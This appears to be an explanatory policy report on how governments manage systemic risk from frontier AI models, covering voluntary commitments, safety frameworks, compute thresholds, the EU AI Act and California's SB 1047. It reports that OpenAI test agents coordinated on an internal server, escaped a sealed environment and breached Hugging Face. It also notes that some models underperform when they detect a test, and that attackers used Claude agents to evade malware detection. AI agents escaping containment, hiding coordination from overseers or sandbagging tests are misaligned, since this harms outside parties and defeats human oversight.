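# How governments manage systemic risks from frontier AI models

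## Systemic risk, frontier models and what a government can require

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. General-purpose means that a single model can write software, summarise research and operate a computer, and other companies can build it into their own products. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Governments treat these models separately from the rest of AI because of systemic risk, which is the chance that a model's most advanced capabilities lead to harm on a very large scale. To manage this risk, governments use measures that range from collecting promises from developers to forbidding a release.

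Very few organisations can build such a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024, a wider group than frontier models, and China produced 24.2%. A regulator therefore has only a handful of companies to watch, which is easier than watching every employer that screens job applications with software, but for most countries those companies are foreign.

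### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase means different things to different people in AI policy, and the differences are large enough to cause real confusion.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The damage must be able to spread at scale from one company's product to the next. *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. According to the recital,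 the risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life, including before release. *Recital 111* attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", so the legal test for whether a model is covered is meant to measure capability, using training compute as a stand-in.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently from the EU's law. They mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and the two they examine are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. They classify biological weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. An official preparing for the EU's law would therefore find job losses and companion apps in their chapter on systemic risks, but not pathogens. A footnote in the report warns of this difference.

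A third meaning comes from banking, where systemic risk is the danger that many institutions fail together because they share the same exposures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) applies this idea to AI, borrowing from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Mehta argues that AI governance examines one model or release at a time, while nobody watches risk build up across companies. If someone finds a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety restrictions) that works on one company's AI agent, it may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

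To track such a build-up Mehta proposes a number for each model, Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector, respectively. An authority would add up the scores of the most important laboratories and tighten safeguards if the total rose quickly, much as bank supervisors raise capital requirements in a credit boom. Because the formula multiplies these values, a very capable model with almost no reach, such as one in a sealed test environment, would score almost zero. To prevent this, Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models. The inputs are estimates, and nobody has yet run the scheme.

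From here on, "systemic risk" has the EU's meaning: large-scale harm arising from a model's most advanced capabilities.

### The dangers that the laws name

Laws on frontier models repeatedly address biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By September 2026, each of these three risks had a documented case outside the laboratory, though the strength of the evidence varies considerably between cases.

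The biological case is the most ambiguous. In May 2026 a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the plan was to engineer mutations that would make the virus more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such work can lead to vaccines, but the company could see that a military research institute would carry it out. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the research without learning whether anyone meant to build a weapon. The case is evidence that people with relevant training seek this kind of help and disguise their purpose, but not that a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

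The evidence on cyberattacks is much firmer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, consistent with Russian state activity, that targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators had automated much of the work with Claude. When a security product detected their malicious software, AI agents rewrote and retested it until the product no longer recognised it. The operators took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. None of this involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so a rule aimed only at the most capable models could miss this kind of misuse.

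Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Five months later OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 turned an internal software server into a message board, used it to share ways of reaching the internet, and went looking for the answers. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and over the next two days they took over large parts of its systems. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment,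 Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, notes that the FBI became involved.

OpenAI did regain control, so the incident came close to the feared event but did not meet the strict definition. It still matters a great deal for the design of rules. It was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a law that takes effect only when a product reaches the market would not have covered that model. The model was also supposedly sealed off, and without the minimum, Mehta's formula would give such a model a score near zero.

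### Why act early, and why wait

Bengio and colleagues argue that three market failures justify government involvement, even though companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid a scandal. The events of 2026 illustrate these failures well.

Much of the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the guests whose hotel Wi-Fi the Russian-linked operators hijacked had no dealings with Anthropic. A company that does not bear the full cost of an accident tends to spend too little on preventing it. Courts can in principle correct this by making the company pay, but victims struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the model's developer shares responsibility with the firms that build on the model and the people who use it.

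Developers also know far more than regulators do. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they often have stronger models in-house than any on sale. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know the significance of this, and the public learned of OpenAI's role only on July 21. An outside authority with no right to request information had little chance of learning what those leaders had not been told in six weeks.

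Competition can also discourage caution, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face similar pressure, above all in the race between the United States and China.

The case for waiting to regulate is that little is known about the risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. They give thresholds on training compute as an example of a rule that may become outdated. Several laws use these thresholds to decide which models to cover, but developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which the thresholds do not count.

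Some critics conclude that lawmakers should regulate how people use the models rather than the models themselves, which spares developers licences and technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate the large developers, whatever models they build. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Banking offers some support for this, since regulators have revised the Basel rules repeatedly. Mehta would have an AI authority review its reporting rules at least once a year.

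How much weight a remote catastrophe deserves is a separate question from how to write the rule. In a 2025 analysis, the California State Assembly called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially catastrophic or even existential, and asked how legislators should weigh that remoteness against the severity. Ball, who worked in the White House after his paper with Ramakrishnan, recalls in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a leaked draft order dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", and that some of his White House colleagues feared state transparency laws more than the catastrophe. He calls that a mistake, and it is hard to disagree after July 2026.

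The worry about premature rules is still reasonable, but it applies most strongly to laws that prescribe a particular test or number. It is a weak objection to a duty to disclose, because disclosure produces the evidence people are waiting for.

### From a promise to an order to stop

The instruments available to a government can be roughly ranked by how much they require of the developer. Those that require more of the developer generally require more of the regulator too, which proposals for new laws often leave out.

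| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the regulator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Keep a public pledge that no law enforces | Bring companies to the table and shame those that break their word |
| Published safety framework | Write down how it finds, measures and limits severe risks | Tell whether the company follows its own plan |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority, within a deadline, about serious harm, security breaches or loss of control | Understand the report and warn those who can act on it |
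| Pre-release access | Hand over the model for testing before the public gets it | Find dangerous capabilities in the time allowed |
| Third-party evaluation | Let outsiders test the model or audit its safety claims | Set standards and recognise competent, independent auditors |
| Licensing | Wait for approval before release | Decide how safe is safe enough, and defend a refusal |
| Order to stop | Halt training, cancel a release or withdraw a model | Learn of the danger in time and check that the company has obeyed |

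The newest voluntary promise is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026. It is a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also describes the standards as voluntary. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

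Safety frameworks have a similar weakness, though they give others a published text to hold the company to. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks can change what a company does. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a precaution, because the model's test results had improved. But Anthropic itself set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way for anyone else to validate such a decision before release.

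Incident reporting requires an office to receive reports and a developer that notices the incident. Mehta notes that in the United States, neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor CAISI, the department's model-testing body, has a mandate to require such reports. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on July 16, three days before monitoring at OpenAI, whose models were responsible, raised the alarm.

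Pre-release access lets the government test models itself before they reach the public. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks American developers to provide this access voluntarily, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period shrank from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. The request applies to certain "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Whether 30 days is enough depends on what testers can see. Mehta's proposal counts an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as five hours of typing questions into it from outside. The ratio is a placeholder, but an hour with full access is surely worth more. Models can also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested, so a test that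 finds no problems may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

OpenAI wants stricter requirements than the executive order, which relies on voluntary submission of models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the company has called for mandatory testing by CAISI and for independent audits. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* adds a call for criminal and civil penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the duties listed in OpenAI's plan depend on being carried out in sequence, but that the plan doesn't state their prerequisites. An auditor, for example, needs a standard to audit against. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, also question the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, since lawyers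 may propose rules that are technically impossible and computer scientists may propose rules that are illegal.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on developers. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, would require developers of the most advanced systems to prove that a model is fit for release. In practice, licensing can be hard to distinguish from a voluntary scheme, because much depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the American system already amounted to licensing by August 2026.

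The Future of Life Institute would also let auditors forbid a release. An order to stop is the most severe measure and the one most affected by what Koonin, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, calls the verification problem. Koonin argues that compliance is harder to check for AI than it was for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, and would rather strengthen society's resilience and ask for transparency from whoever is at the frontier. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI voluntarily quarantined the research model and delayed training runs, which it could do because the model had never left its servers. An order to withdraw an open-weight model comes too late, because anyone can download its trained parameters once it is released.

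## National AI strategies and the first voluntary promises, 2017 to 2024

Governments had AI strategies aimed at growth years before they had any policy on frontier models. China published an ambitious one in July 2017, and the United States followed in February 2019, when President Trump created the American AI Initiative. Neither government planned for the dangers described above, mostly because the models that pose them did not exist yet.

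### Two plans for growth

China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council measured success mainly by the size of the industry and China's standing in the world.

| Year | Core AI industry (RMB) | Related industries (RMB) | Standing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
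| 2020 | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | In step with the most advanced countries | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | World-leading in some technologies | First AI laws, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More complete laws and ethical norms |

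The 2030 target for the core industry was roughly $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The State Council did not give a total for public spending. It announced a large state research project on basic theory and shared technologies, told existing science programmes to support AI, offered tax incentives to small firms and start-ups, and expected private investors to supply much of the rest of the funding.

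The State Council warned in the plan that AI could disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations, and it wanted development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". But much of the plan's section on security is about how the state can use AI, such as for police video analysis and early warning of threats to social stability.

The American strategy, set out in the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), was thinner, with no new money and no numerical target. Trump told agencies that fund research to make AI a priority, to budget an appropriate amount for it, and to report each year which programmes they had counted towards that priority and what they expected to spend. Such reports can show that an agency spent money on AI, but not whether the country stayed ahead in it. The order also aimed to open federal data and computing power to researchers and to "reduce barriers"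 to the use of AI. It mentioned safety in connection with testing products, setting technical standards that would make systems harder to attack, and winning public trust.

The order gave much more weight to foreign rivals. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* compares it with a 2016 White House report, which treated national security as one of many things AI might affect. By 2019, national security had become a main reason for wanting AI. Three days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. At that point, neither government was asking whether a model could be too risky to release.

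### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, the following March. The Chinese plan had treated AI largely as tools for particular sectors, such as hospitals, courts and roads. Now the public could use a single model to write essays, computer code and legal arguments, and no one could predict everything else it might be able to do.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory did so. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind these models, as well as the heads of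 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics suspected the companies of advertising the power of their products or of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals, but politicians found it harder to ignore a warning from the people building the technology than one from campaigners.

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

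The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. These tests would cover risks including chemical, biological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Finally, they promised to make AI-generated sound and images identifiable, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, support research on risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

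The commitments had no deadline. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others then available, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 would have had no obligations (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

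A company that did nothing to keep its promises faced no penalty, and the White House had no procedure for checking. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues businesses that deceive consumers, could in principle have acted against a company for breaking a public promise. But it would first have had to show what the promise required, which is difficult when the wording is as vague as "empower" a safety team.

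### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments made the next set of promises at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

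The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, and support an international research network. The only date they set was for another meeting in 2024. Each country could choose its own approach, and the declaration has no provision for countries that do nothing. No company signed it. The governments stated that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Britain got somewhat more from the summit. Its government launched AISI, its testing institute, and a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged leading laboratories to publish their safety policies before the summit.

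At the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024, sixteen organisations turned that encouragement into a promise with a deadline by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, a Chinese start-up now called Z.ai. Four more had joined by February 2025. China's government had backed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the one at Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

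The Seoul promises were far more specific than the White House ones. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. It would:

- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, in a form that allows someone to check whether a model has crossed them
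- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so

Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They could also withhold details that were commercially sensitive or would increase risk if published, though they were supposed to share these with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company that missed the deadline risked only bad publicity.

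### What the companies did

Wang and colleagues turned the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, the latest to sign, got 13%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and both had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

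A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise. Only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and got their points automatically. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would surely have done anyway to sell them. The study therefore measures how much companies disclose, and does not show what they would have done without the promises.

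The Seoul promise is easier to check because it committed each company to publishing a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that did not keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

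The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, still lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories without a framework, well over a year after the deadline. The 12 successes also overstate the Seoul summit's effect, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before it. The summit led to nine at most, which is still a real result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

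*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what all 12 frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from measures that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

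A low score is not in itself a breach of the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. The scores are also based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Such wording often prevents outsiders from assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the signatories had agreed should be possible.

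Of the voluntary promises, the pledge to pause when a model approaches a danger threshold has weakened the most. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its grades partly reflect the opinions of the seven outside experts who assign them, but the changes are in the companies' own documents. Information sharing has a similar gap. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, a few weeks before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

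### Why governments drew different conclusions

The Biden administration never regarded voluntary promises as sufficient. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and announced a forthcoming executive order. President Biden signed that order in October 2023. Trump later revoked it, but nobody withdrew the promises, which remained in place for a time after the order ended.

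Shortly before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This was a defensible response to the evidence dilemma in 2023. Voluntary promises were quick to obtain and easy to revise. People interviewed for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article by the news site Transformer, also valued them as a way for policymakers to see how a rule might work before writing it into law.

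The European Union and California later turned these voluntary prototypes into law by requiring safety frameworks from the largest developers. The compliance record helps explain why. Eight of 20 companies had ignored a public deadline without penalty, and the rest had decided for themselves how much to commit to. The retreat from pause pledges is also unsurprising, because competition makes a promise to stop hardest to keep just when it matters, whereas a law can bind all the competitors in its territory at once.

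Making a company's own framework legally binding creates a new difficulty, though. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause commits itself to very little, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

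## Laws triggered by training compute, 2023 and 2024

A law on frontier models must define the models it covers more precisely than "the most capable models of the day", because companies need to know before they spend money on training whether the law will apply, and courts need something they can check. In 2023 and 2024 the White House, the European Union and the California legislature all chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act sets it at 10^25.

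Only the European rule took lasting effect. Trump revoked Biden's order, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California did use the 10^26 threshold again a year later, in a narrower law, SB 53.

### Working out a model's training compute

Developers can estimate the number from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

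Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the model takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024:

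6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The EU's presumption covers this model, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations does not. To reach that threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model in the example used 40 billion parameters per token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. A developer also has to add the operations used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

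### Biden's order: reports to the Commerce Department

Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, so he relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

Section 4.2 of *EO 14110*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), applied to companies that were developing a model above the line or showed an intent to do so. They had to keep the government informed about:

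- their training plans, and the protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the security around them
- the results of red-team tests, and any steps taken to improve on them

The federal standards institute, NIST, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or replicate itself.

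The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. A model that specialises in proteins or genomes can be useful, and perhaps dangerous, at a much smaller size than a general-purpose model.

Biden's executive order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their hardware.

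The duties in section 4.2 only required companies to report information. The department could not use them to delay a release, and a company that reported alarming test results had met its obligation. The 10^26 threshold was meant to be temporary, since the order required the department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

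### The EU AI Act: a presumption and a power to designate

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

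The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute, or related figures such as the cost, duration and energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
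- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The developer of a model that the Act covers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, which is faster than amending the Act.

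Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the strongest public model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below the US one. The EU's lower threshold therefore covered models already in use, while Biden's order was aimed at the next generation.

### SB 1047: duties before training and before release

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, went much further than Biden's order. Its text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost above $100 million, based on the market price of cloud computing. Its duties applied at several points in the model's life.

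| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol specific enough for others to check compliance |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place |
| Every year | Review the protocol, hire an independent auditor (from 2026), and send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior executive |
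| Within 72 hours | Report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a serious failure of controls |

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably serious harms also counted.

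If there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and testing. The developer judged the risk itself and did not need a licence or anyone's approval, but the attorney general could challenge its judgement in court and ask for an order to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

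Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models because others can modify them. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, became the developer of the resulting model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over modified copies. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, which is a sensible limit for open-weight models.

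Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance. The California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous" in its analysis, partly because they would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a law for California alone might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

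He also complained that the bill's standards did not depend on how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Even the most basic functions faced strict standards if a large model performed them. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with the technology.

The complaint about use is the weakest of these. It fits a law on automated hiring or medical decisions, but the harms SB 1047 addressed depend mostly on what a model can do, and some can arise before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A duty that begins before training could have applied to the research model involved, if it met the bill's two criteria.

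Newsom was partly wrong about whether SB 1047 could keep pace with the technology. The bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the $100 million cost floor was fixed except for inflation, and only the legislature could change it. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold as training became more efficient, the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $30 million to train. Newsom's warning about small models has held up, although the following year he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold.

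### Why legislators chose compute

California's SB 53 later listed criteria for a good definition. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, on Public.Law, the state's technology department must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how easy that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Developers plan large training runs months ahead and know roughly how many operations each will take, so they can tell in advance whether a compute threshold will apply and prepare their security and tests in time. The threshold is a single number. It exempts nearly everyone, since a university group or a start-up building an app on another company's model uses far fewer than 10^26 operations.

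Large runs are also physically hard to hide. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100, a developer would need some 30,000 of them to reach 10^26 operations in about three months, along with a building and a power supply to match. Governments can track purchases of that size, and Biden's reports on clusters were meant to help them begin doing so.

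Compute also goes along with capability, as long as the method of training stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each made up of four models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and fitted this relationship:

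capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the training method. The average value of k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. By these figures, the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds equals a little over eight months of progress at the frontier.

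### Better training methods erode the line

But b rises too. Ho and colleagues held k constant and measured how quickly b had increased among leading models. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take under 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

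The estimate is very uncertain. The two older generations of Llama imply fourfold or fivefold yearly gains, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, a result Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The choice of rate matters a great deal when deciding how often to revise a law.

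| Assumed gain in efficiency | Compute after one year for what takes 10^26 today | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ho and colleagues, low end) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Doubling every 16 months (Reason Foundation) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold a year (Ho and colleagues, high end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

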